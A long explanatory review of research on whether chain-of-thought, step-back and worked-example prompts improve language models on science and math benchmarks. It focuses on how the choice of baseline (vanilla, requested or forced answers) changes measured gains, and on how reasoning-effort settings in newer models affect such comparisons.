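Wang and colleagues also had a model sort GPT-3.5's errors by the missing skill, and people checked its work. Calculation accounted for 29.0% of the errors with the plain prompt and 13.6% with chain-of-thought. The share of errors in causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%, and the share in breaking the problem down rose from 18.3% to 25.4%. Total accuracy barely changed, so chain-of-thought seems to have replaced one kind of mistake with others. Writing Python code was a better remedy for GPT-4's arithmetic. With worked examples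 in the prompt, its accuracy was 30.4% when it calculated in words and 43.2% when it wrote code. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 28.5% when it switched to code.

In early 2023, Hebenstreit et al. (*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, 2024) tested ten prompts on six models, using 33 questions from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets are about science: WorldTree, which has primary-school questions, and OpenBookQA. Their "direct" baseline is a vanilla prompt, containing only the question and the answer options. They scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for guessing, so 0 means chance and 1 means every answer is right.

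| Prompt | WorldTree, six models | OpenBookQA, six models | All six datasets, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way …" | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Add helpful facts, then answer sub-questions | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

On the science questions, "Let's think step by step" scored slightly below the question alone, but the margins of error were roughly ±0.06 to 0.09, so no prompt clearly beat another. GPT-4 gained more across all six datasets. Its average was already 0.97 on WorldTree and 0.91 on OpenBookQA, so most of that gain must have come from the medical and general-knowledge questions.

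Results are similar for newer models. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten non-reasoning models on 769 questions from university quantum science courses, each with eight answer options, with and without a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt improved accuracy for many of the models, but generally only slightly. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4.1, which were already strong, had some of the largest gains. Many of the older and weaker models barely improved, probably because writing more steps does not make up for missing physics knowledge.

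Long reasoning can also go wrong after correct algebra. One question is whether two measurable quantities are enough to identify the state of a rotating system. Experts rated it easy, but the models averaged only 29.2%. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b correctly found two states with the same value of the first quantity, but it concluded that the two quantities were not enough because it overlooked that the second differs between those states.

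### Stating the principles first

In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, step-back prompting scored 4.1 points higher than zero-shot chain-of-thought on average. *RAISE* compares the two on harder questions, but with a different version of step-back. In the original, the model states the principles behind the whole question once. In *RAISE*, the model first splits the question into subquestions, then states a principle for each one and uses it to solve that subquestion. For the gas problem, it might name one law for the change in temperature and another for the change in volume, whereas in the original it would name only the ideal gas law.

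This version splits the question into parts and also states principles. The same experiment includes least-to-most prompting, which splits the question in the same way but states no principles, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of the principles. The researchers drew 199 questions per category from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test.

| Test | Model | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions only | Subquestions with principles |
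|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.4% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 45.5% | 42.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| SuperGPQA, medium science | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| SuperGPQA, hard science | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| SuperGPQA, hard engineering | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| MMLU Pro, chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 24.6% | 22.7% |
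| MMLU Pro, biology | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| MMLU, college chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 45.4% | 43.0% |

Averaged over the nine rows, the step-back version scored 0.6 points higher than chain-of-thought and 0.9 points lower than the subquestions alone. On GPQA it beat chain-of-thought with all three models, but by only three questions out of 198 for GPT-4o mini and four for Mistral. With Llama it won by 12 questions, which raised the score from below the 25% expected from guessing to just above it. There is no direct-answer or vanilla baseline, so we can't tell how much any of these methods improved on asking the plain question.

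Using the stated principles to search Wikipedia did not help on GPQA either. Accuracy fell from 28.3% to 21.7% for Llama and from 44.4% to 43.4% for Mistral, and stayed at 42.4% for GPT-4o mini. On TimeQA, by contrast, searching for the broader question helped. In physics, a broad query tends to retrieve an overview. For a subquestion about the reduced mass of a two-atom molecule, the step-back query described the concept in general terms. The query from the paper's own method, which tries to capture the reasoning a subquestion needs, contained the formula. That method scored 51.0% on GPQA with Mistral.

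The German Physics Olympiad provides a test with a true vanilla baseline. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, the researchers gave GPT-4o six mechanics problems with four prompts:

- the problem alone;
- a general request for a detailed explanation with explicit assumptions;
- the same request, plus an instruction to state the assumptions, identify the relevant physics concepts, solve the problem with them and check the result;
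- all of this, plus a worked example.

The third prompt resembles step-back prompting done in a single call. Two raters marked 20 solutions for each combination of problem and prompt, using the competition's marking schemes, which also give credit for intermediate steps.

The researchers measured the differences in Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The general request scored 0.65 above the problem alone, and the principles-first prompt scored 0.52 above it, so asking for the concepts did no better than asking for a detailed explanation. Some of the lead over the problem alone may come from the marking, since answers to a request for a full explanation are more likely to show working that earns marks. Neither prompt differed significantly from the problem alone on any single problem. Switching to the reasoning model o1-preview with the same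 general request made a much larger difference (d = 1.88).

GPT-4o's mistakes on these problems suggest that naming the concepts helped so little because the errors came from failing to use intermediate results, not from missing the relevant laws. In a problem about a capsizing iceberg, it correctly worked out how much of the ice is under water, then often ignored this when calculating the energy. In another, about a helicopter on Mars, most solutions calculated the planet's gravity and then left it out of the final formula.

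In the same study, the researchers generated half of the solutions six weeks after the others, with identical prompts, and GPT-4o's scores on some problems differed significantly between the two batches. They suspect an unannounced change to the model. Anyone comparing prompts on a commercial model could mistake such a change for an effect of the prompt if they tested one prompt before it and another after it.

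Two other experiments include prompts that ask for relevant knowledge first. Hebenstreit et al. tried an instruction to add "helpful knowledge and important additional facts" before working through sub-questions, and it scored 0.01 to 0.02 below the question alone on both science sets. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested GPT-5 on pictures of simple mechanical setups, comparing a direct-answer prompt with one that guides the model through physical principles. On questions about pulling a sheet of paper from under an object, which test Newton's first law, the guided prompt raised accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. On questions about balancing levers, it helped little.

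### Worked examples

The effect of a solved example in a science prompt depends heavily on how well the example matches the question. The physics Olympiad example was a small mass sliding round a vertical loop, which requires conservation of energy and centripetal force. On a problem about rockets and satellites that requires the same two ideas, GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the example than with any other prompt. Over all six problems, adding the example to the principles-first prompt made no difference to scores (d = 0.00).

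On the local chemistry Olympiad exams, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved more with examples than with written steps. Its score rose from 30.9% to 37.5% with four examples and to 33.8% when it was asked to write out its reasoning. On the national exams, it did better with written steps (36.0%) than with examples (at most 32.6%). Five examples raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 48.3% to 50.7% on the local exams but lowered it from 51.6% to 49.9% on the national ones. It gained far more from writing out the steps.

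Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, returned to SciBench with DeepSeek-R1 on 193 physics problems without pictures. They compared chain-of-thought with and without three worked examples, and had no plain prompt. Three other models did worse with the examples:

| Model | Chain-of-thought, no examples | Chain-of-thought, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.9% | 81.3% |
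| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| R1-distill-LLaMA-70B | 62.8% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 59.5% | 37.1% |

Dan and colleagues attribute much of R1's gain to classical mechanics, where they report a rise from 62.5% to 84.8%. In thermodynamics they report a fall to 66.1%. The 84.8% and 66.1% were probably swapped. There were 66 problems in thermodynamics and 56 in classical mechanics, and 84.8% is 56 out of 66, while 66.1% is 37 out of 56. Swapping them back gives a gain of about 4 points in mechanics and 8 in thermodynamics, and the average stays the same.

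Their comparison with older models has a larger error. They list GPT-4-Turbo's physics average as 43.9%, but the three figures they averaged match SciBench's results for two chemistry textbooks and for all subjects combined. The physics figures average about 29%, so R1 leads by about 47 points. No prompt change in any of these studies made a difference close to that size.

### The comparisons side by side

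Gains in the table are in percentage points unless it gives another measure.

| Study | Models | Questions | Prompts compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Five non-reasoning, three reasoning | GPQA Diamond, 198 | Direct-answer and chain-of-thought | +4.4 to +13.5 for non-reasoning models, −3.3 to +3.1 for reasoning models |
| Cui and colleagues | Three non-reasoning, two reasoning | Chemistry Olympiad, 473 with pictures | Direct-answer and chain-of-thought | +1.3 to +26.3 for non-reasoning models, at most +1.1 for reasoning models |
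| Wang and colleagues | Four commercial models | SciBench, text problems from ten textbooks | Vanilla and chain-of-thought | −5.3 to +2.6 |
| Hebenstreit et al. | Six models from early 2023 | WorldTree and OpenBookQA, 33 each | Vanilla and "Let's think step by step" | −0.05 and −0.04 in alpha |
| Minami and colleagues | Ten non-reasoning | QuantumBench, 769 | Vanilla and chain-of-thought | Mostly small gains |
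| *RAISE* | Mistral Small 3.1, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond and parts of SuperGPQA, MMLU Pro and MMLU | Chain-of-thought and step-back on subquestions | Step-back −6.5 to +6.1, average +0.6 |
| *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* | GPT-4o | Six mechanics problems | Vanilla, detailed explanation, principles first | Principles first 0.52 above vanilla and 0.10 below detailed explanation (Cohen's d) |
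| *PhysicsMind* | GPT-5 | Pictures of mechanical setups | Direct-answer and principles first | +5.0 on Newton's first law |
| Dan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and three others | SciBench physics, 193 | Chain-of-thought without and with examples | +5.4 for R1, −3.2 to −22.4 for the others |

### Calculation and recall

Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought mainly helps with symbolic tasks, so it should produce large gains in physics and small ones in descriptive biology. Some of these results fit that pattern. GPT-4.1-mini gained about 23 points over all 473 chemistry Olympiad questions, many of which require a calculation or reading a graph. "Let's think step by step" brought no gain on primary-school science questions, which mostly require recall.

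Other results show small or inconsistent gains from chain-of-thought on questions that require calculation. Of the 769 QuantumBench questions, 575 require algebra and 144 a numerical calculation, 93% in total. If GPT-4o's gains per question on MMLU Pro carried over, chain-of-thought would add about 36 points, but Minami and colleagues found mostly small gains. SciBench consists almost entirely of calculations, and its physics results are mixed. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4-Turbo gained 5.5 points on the general physics textbook and 10.6 on classical dynamics but lost 1.5 on thermodynamics. GPT-4 lost 1.4 points on general physics and 6.4 on classical dynamics, and stayed level on thermodynamics.

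Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Sprague et al. and Cui et al. measured gains against direct answers, whereas the baselines in QuantumBench and SciBench left the model free to derive its answer. Models are most likely to do this unasked on calculations, so a vanilla prompt would hide the gain on the questions where written steps matter most. Comparing physics with biology requires the same baseline for both. Even using direct answers for both may not be enough, because Ariel et al. found that forcing a direct answer, instead of requesting one, reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five.

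Step-back prompting shows no clearer pattern by subject, though one would expect stated principles to help most where a few laws govern many questions. In *RAISE*, it beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points in biology but lost by 2.7 on MMLU Pro chemistry and 6.5 on college chemistry. Liao and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a small lead in physics and a loss in clinical knowledge. In *RAISE*, splitting the question without stating any principles gained 2.1 points in biology, and the principles added another 2.5. In chemistry, splitting the question lowered the score by 0.9 points on MMLU Pro and 4.1 on the college test, and the principles took off about 2 more on each. Chemistry calculations usually carry quantities from one step to the next, so a model that handles each part under its own principle has more places to lose a number.

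## Does the vanilla baseline already contain reasoning?

The vanilla baseline usually contains reasoning when the question needs a calculation. This makes the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting smaller, even if writing out steps helps just as much. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model solves 80% of a set of physics questions when it writes out steps and 50% when it doesn't. If it never writes steps unasked, adding "think step by step" raises accuracy by 30 points. If it writes them unasked for 60% of the questions, the baseline rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68% and the gain falls to 12 points.

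### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that ChatGPT solved 75.8% of GSM8K's problems when given only the question, 44.0% when the prompt also ended with a cue for the answer, and 74.4% with "Let's think step by step". Chain-of-thought prompting therefore scored 1.4 points below the first baseline and 30.4 above the second. ChatGPT wrote out the arithmetic unprompted, and Chen and colleagues suspected that it had learned to do so from similar problems in its training data. On puzzles about who holds which ball after several swaps, it tended to answer without steps, and chain-of-thought prompting scored about 30 points above either baseline.

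Models trained specifically for mathematics go further. Mathstral, for example, writes a complete solution when given only the question, according to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026).

The best evidence on science questions comes from *Thinking Inertia* by Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026). They turned off the reasoning mode of four models and gave them MMLU's questions, with no instruction except to put the final answer in a box. GPT-5.5 then read the text before each answer and judged whether it contained a step of inference, such as calculating a value or ruling out an option. Five human annotators checked 600 replies from the wider study and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average. The table also shows how accuracy in STEM subjects changed when the prompt said "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

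| Model | Replies with reasoning, humanities | Replies with reasoning, STEM | STEM accuracy, plain question → answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6% | 60.2% | 83.0% → 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1% | 59.7% | 91.3% → 84.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.8% | 85.5% | 90.6% → 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7% | 83.5% | 94.4% → 88.9% |

Qwen3-32B reasoned in 4% of its humanities replies and 60% of its STEM replies. For a model like this, a comparison with a vanilla baseline misses more of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in physics than in history, so it will understate the extra benefit in subjects that involve calculation. Qwen3-235B lost almost no accuracy when told to give only the answer, but a third of its STEM replies still contained reasoning.

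Lei and colleagues also tried a "Think step by step" prompt on MMLU Pro, which mixes science with other subjects:

| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Answer only | Gain over plain question | Gain over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 48.4% | +0.8 | +9.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | 68.6% | 57.8% | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.9% | 78.6% | 76.3% | +0.7 | +2.3 |

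Qwen3-32B gains the least of the three models over the plain question and the most over the answer-only prompt. Removing the written steps lowers the two smaller models' scores by 8 and 11 points, so the steps still matter on this test, although the first column of gains alone gives the opposite impression.

The answer format also affects how often a model reasons. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B numerical questions from MMLU and MMLU Pro in three forms. The model reasoned in 37% of replies when it had to check a proposed answer, 87% when it had to choose from options, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. Across all six models in the study, 99.7% of replies to the open-ended mathematics problems contained reasoning. SciBench also asks for numbers without options, so a vanilla prompt there probably works almost like a chain-of-thought prompt for models of this generation.

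Models can still reason in their replies to GPQA Diamond questions when their reasoning mode is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models with the mode off, and a judge model found reasoning in 96% to 100% of the replies, which averaged more than 1,200 tokens. But the only prompt printed in the paper, for a mathematics problem, asks the model to reason step by step. If the GPQA prompts did the same, the results show that turning the mode off does not suppress reasoning, but they don't show how the models respond to a plain question.

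### Requested and forced answers

Of 20 published comparisons, 16 let the model reason in the baseline, including those by Hebenstreit et al. and Meincke et al. Ariel et al. measured how much the choice of baseline changes the results.

The main experiment used 29 open-weight models from five families, with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, with MATH-500 limited to the 398 questions that have numerical answers. The models were tested with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and with two baselines. The requested baseline asked for the answer alone. In the forced baseline, the researchers began the response with an opened answer box and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

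Small changes in wording and layout can change accuracy, so the experiment averaged each condition's results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. It was then repeated on seven more models: six open-weight models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off.

The researchers measured w, the share of requested answers that ran past 16 tokens. Measuring w requires only the length of each reply, not an answer key. The average w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but on GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

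Only some long replies contain reasoning. A judge model read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and found a step towards the answer in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of the short replies contained a step, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. Models also wrote long replies more often on questions that other models got wrong. The baseline therefore contains the most reasoning on hard questions, where written steps can help most.

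The wording of the request changed w a great deal. When the prompt didn't mention working, w was 100% on GSM8K. That prompt is close to a vanilla one, so the vanilla baseline does already contain reasoning on grade-school arithmetic. Even with the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long. Average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings.

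### The correction formula

Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought and F its accuracy in the forced baseline. Ariel and colleagues assume that long requested answers are right as often as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as often as forced answers. The accuracy in the requested baseline, R, is then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

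C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

If a model writes long replies to a share w of the questions, its chain-of-thought gain over requested answers is therefore only 1 − w times its gain over forced answers. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max had a w of 0.79 and gained 16.0 points over its forced answers. The predicted gain over its requested answers is 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, and the measured gain was 2.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Chain-of-thought looks almost useless for this model by the usual measure only because the model already reasoned in about four out of five baseline answers.

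The assumption is only roughly true for the other models. On the MATH-500 questions that the 29 models answered at length, accuracy was 17.7% with forced answers, 38.0% with requested answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. The long requested answers therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from forced answers to chain-of-thought. On the questions the models answered briefly, accuracy was 24.3% with requested answers and 27.9% with forced answers.

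### How the baseline changes the conclusions

On GSM8K, the choice of baseline changed which of two models appeared to benefit more from chain-of-thought prompting. When asked for the answer alone, Llama-3.1-70B scored 56.4% and Mistral Large 3 scored 56.5%. Chain-of-thought raised these scores to 95.1% and 96.8%, gains of about 39 and 40 points. But despite the answer-only instruction, Llama had written long replies to 41% of the questions, while Mistral had done so for almost none. With forced answers, Llama's baseline fell to 34.5% and Mistral's stayed nearly the same at 56.2%, so the gain from chain-of-thought became about 61 points for Llama and 41 for Mistral.

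Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of the 29 models in this way. Switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in 20% of the pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of those pairs had similar gains, so some reversals matter little. But of the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 reversed. Prompt wording had a much smaller effect, as two random templates with the same baseline gave the same order for 92% to 96% of the pairs.

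On MATH-500, forced-baseline gains ordered 84 of 406 pairs of models differently from requested-baseline gains. Multiplying the forced-baseline gains by 1 − w, as the formula does, cut this to 24. On GSM8K, it cut the number from 83 to 48. When the prompt didn't mention working, switching the baseline reversed 49.8% of the GSM8K pairs, about what chance would give. This is expected when w is 100%, because the formula then predicts no gain for any model, leaving only small differences to rank them by.

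The claim that chain-of-thought helps larger models more also depends on the baseline. The researchers tested it on eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series with the requested baseline and in four with the forced baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series with the requested baseline and in all eight with the forced baseline.

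They also compared models by baseline accuracy. On MATH-500, a model that was 10 points more accurate gained about 0.3 points more from chain-of-thought with the requested baseline and 10.7 points more with the forced baseline. Meincke and colleagues concluded that older and smaller models benefit most, but they used requested answers, so this pattern may partly reflect how often stronger models reason unasked. Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mid-sized models on chemistry questions using a letter-only prompt, and their result should be checked for the same effect.

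Adding five solved examples that show only the answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline, where the model could write freely, and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced baseline. The examples taught the models to reply with a bare number, and w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, they therefore removed useful reasoning that the forced baseline did not contain. Examples can also hinder reasoning models for other reasons. The baseline in the original chain-of-thought experiments by Wei and colleagues used answer-only examples, so it was probably closer to a forced baseline than a request without examples would have been.

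Another published finding, that chain-of-thought helps symbolic tasks more than language tasks, holds under both baselines. The gap was 14.5 points with requested answers and 18.2 with forced ones. This supports Sprague and colleagues, who had checked that their direct replies gave the answer almost immediately.

### Where forced answers and the correction fail

None of the four benchmarks in this experiment tests science. GSM8K and MATH-500 cover mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard covers logic and language, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers held back HotpotQA to test their findings. Lei and colleagues show that the same problem exists in STEM subjects, but nobody in these studies has checked the formula there.

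On HotpotQA the formula did not help. Chain-of-thought added little (the median gain was 0.7 points), and the answers are often long names, so a long reply was a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of the replies longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Biology questions that ask for a short description in words would probably have the same problem, whereas a physics question with a numerical answer is closer to GSM8K.

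Starting a model's reply for it can also change its accuracy for reasons unrelated to written reasoning. Forcing the answers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.2% to 50.7%, although it wrote long replies to only 4% of the questions in the requested baseline. Neither baseline therefore isolates the value of written steps for this model. Leaving it out lowered the share of reversed pairs on MATH-500 only from 21% to 18%.

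Other models do worse when the start of the reply is written for them. Lei and colleagues started replies with "The answer is" and an open box, and scored whatever the model put in the box. In about a third of its replies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the box empty, never closed it or filled it with something unreadable. Qwen3-235B sometimes calculated inside the box, writing "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" where only the answer belonged. On multiple-choice questions, the four models tested this way averaged 59.9%, nearly 13 points below their accuracy when simply told to answer without reasoning. A gain measured against such answers partly reflects these formatting failures.

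### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on how people will use the result. Someone who types science questions into a chat window wants to know whether adding a sentence to the prompt will help, so the comparison should be with the vanilla baseline. The model's unprompted reasoning belongs in this baseline because the user gets it anyway. For the Qwen3 models on MMLU Pro, the extra sentence changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

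When a program needs only the answer, for example to fill in a spreadsheet, the right baseline is the requested one, with the exact wording the program will use. On GSM8K, rewording the one-sentence request changed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs, compared with 1% of pairs when the same rewordings were used under the forced baseline.

The forced baseline is best for measuring what the written steps contribute. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used it on a model that predicts future events. The forced answer matched the model's usual answer after free reasoning on 67% of the questions, and free reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points. A vanilla prompt could not have shown this, because the model would have reasoned in both conditions.

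Measuring chain-of-thought gains against the wrong baseline can lead a team to choose the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team used requested answers in practice but chose models by their gains over the forced baseline, it lost 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500 (9.6 without Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and 8.8 on GSM8K, compared with choosing by gains over the requested baseline. With the opposite mistake, it lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that does not yet know how it will use the models can test half its trial questions with each baseline, which lowered the worst-case loss on all four benchmarks, for example from 2.8 to 1.8 points on GSM8K.

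### Adding step-back to the comparison

Let S be the accuracy with step-back prompting. Its lead over chain-of-thought, S − C, does not involve a baseline, so reasoning in the baseline cannot change it. *RAISE*, which has no vanilla or direct-answer condition, can still show whether stating principles beats writing steps alone. The gain over the requested baseline does depend on w:

S − R = (S − C) + (1 − w)(C − F)

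As w grows, only the part of step-back's gain that comes from written steps shrinks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model scores 50% with forced answers, 65% with chain-of-thought and 67% with step-back. Against the forced baseline, the gains are 15 and 17 points, so step-back's gain is about 13% larger. If w is 0.8, the requested baseline scores 62% and the gains fall to 3 and 5 points. Step-back's gain is now two-thirds larger, although its lead is still 2 points. Multiplying step-back's whole gain by 1 − w would therefore correct too much, giving 3.4 points instead of 5.

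The same issue affects the original step-back results. PaLM-2L scored 1.4 points lower on physics with chain-of-thought than with the vanilla prompt. Either written steps did not help it, or it was already writing them under the vanilla prompt. Zheng and colleagues let the model reply freely, and say they used PaLM-2L to judge the replies because current models often write long answers. Without an answer-only condition, there is no way to tell which explanation is right. The 7-point gain over the vanilla prompt is therefore weak evidence of how much step-back would add to a bare answer, but the 8.2-point lead over chain-of-thought is unaffected.

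However, that lead can shrink in a similar way if the chain-of-thought replies already state the principles, which may be why GPT-4 gained so little from step-back. Counting how many chain-of-thought replies name the governing law before calculating would show how much was left for step-back to add, just as w does for written steps. Someone would have to read a sample of the replies to get this count, because reply length cannot measure it.

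## Do these prompts still matter for models trained to reason?

A chain-of-thought prompt makes useful reasoning more probable by changing the model's input. Training a reasoning model changes its parameters instead, so that such reasoning is probable whatever the prompt. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* reports that OpenAI has stated it did this with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour replies that earn a reward, such as those with correct answers.

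When a model already reasons by default, a phrase in the prompt can help only if it improves that reasoning. The formula of Ariel and colleagues predicts the same for a model that reasons in nearly every baseline reply.

### Reasoning as a setting

Developers now control reasoning mainly through the effort setting, and some models do not allow reasoning to be switched off:

| Developer | Models | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
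|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or lower |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest setting is "low" |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with the setting "none" |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |

These entries come from the developers' documentation, mainly Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and a Google page on Gemini. Anthropic warns that a request to disable reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error.

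Even when reasoning is "always on", a model may answer some questions without it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a multistep mathematics problem triggers long reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply at high effort and above. With other models or lower settings, a question about the parts of a cell may get an immediate answer, while the gas question would trigger reasoning. Lei and colleagues found a similar split between humanities and STEM questions in models whose reasoning mode was off.

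A phrase in the prompt can still increase or decrease how much a model reasons. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" for more reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating" for less. The second phrase does not reliably reduce reasoning on Claude Haiku 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.2, an instruction of this sort did not stop the model from reasoning at medium effort or above. Anthropic therefore tells developers to set the effort level first and add a phrase only if the result still doesn't suit them.

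The change also removes some baselines that earlier experiments relied on. An answer-only prompt no longer guarantees that the model answers without reasoning. The forced baseline requires the evaluator to write the first words of the reply, and Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject such requests. MMLU's original scoring compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not report token probabilities while they reason.

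Even the vanilla baseline now depends on the model's default reasoning effort, which the evaluator may not notice. Claude Fable 5.2 starts at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 start with reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. Two studies that send these models the same bare question at default settings therefore measure different things. OpenAI also warns that higher effort can lead GPT-5.5 to overthink when the instructions conflict or the task has no clear stopping point.

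### When examples become a distraction

Prompts become less useful for some models that have learned to write out solutions, even though they are not full reasoning models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* compares three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral-7B was specially trained in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B is a general model without that specialization.

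The researchers gave each model the bare question, the question with "Let's think step by step", or the question after 1 to 16 solved examples. The examples came either from GSM8K's human-written solutions or from the model's own correct solutions to other problems. The researchers drew them at random and averaged the scores over ten draws. For each kind of example, the table gives the best score among all the variants, which biases the comparison in favor of the prompts with examples.

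| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points and raised Llama's by 13. Qwen lost only 1 point, based on its best score with human-written examples in the paper's results, 87.6%. The paper's text gives that score as 83.4%, which would make the loss 5 points.

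The proposed explanation is a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A solved example guides the model towards writing steps, but it also makes the model adapt to someone else's style, follow a format and process an unrelated problem. Llama needed the guidance. It first answered 16 liters when asked how much water is in a mixture of fruit drinks, then worked out the correct answer, 15, and then went back to 16. Mathstral wrote a complete solution to the same problem without being prompted to, so an example could only distract it.

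The fourth row of the table supports this account. When the examples were in Mathstral's own style, the loss disappeared, but they still did no better than the bare question. The human-written solutions may also have led the model to write less working, which would be a separate cause of the loss. The study does not separate the two explanations.

Some of the apparent benefit of adding examples was only a matter of format. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% under a strict rule that looked for the answer after a particular marker, because 96.5% of its replies had no valid answer there. When the researchers asked the model to state the final number from the same solutions, it scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1% under the strict rule, but this rise came from learning where to put the answer, not from greater ability.

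Few-shot chain-of-thought is a common baseline for new models and methods. On Mathstral, it scored nearly 10 points lower than the bare question, so a new method that only matched the bare question would appear to improve on the baseline by that much. The same may be true of science questions, since worked examples lowered the SciBench physics scores of three of the four models that Dan and colleagues tested.

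### Adding constraints across model generations

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested whether a stricter prompt helps stronger models. The three prompts, also run on GSM8K, placed increasing limits on the model:

- the question alone;
- the question with a request to think step by step and then state the final answer clearly;
- a constrained prompt that called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", allowed only the numbers and relationships in the problem, forbade outside common sense and required every calculation to be shown.

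Khan asked each question once. The older models got 100 questions and GPT-5 got both those and the full test.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 questions | GPT-4o, 100 questions | GPT-5, 100 questions | GPT-5, 1,317 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
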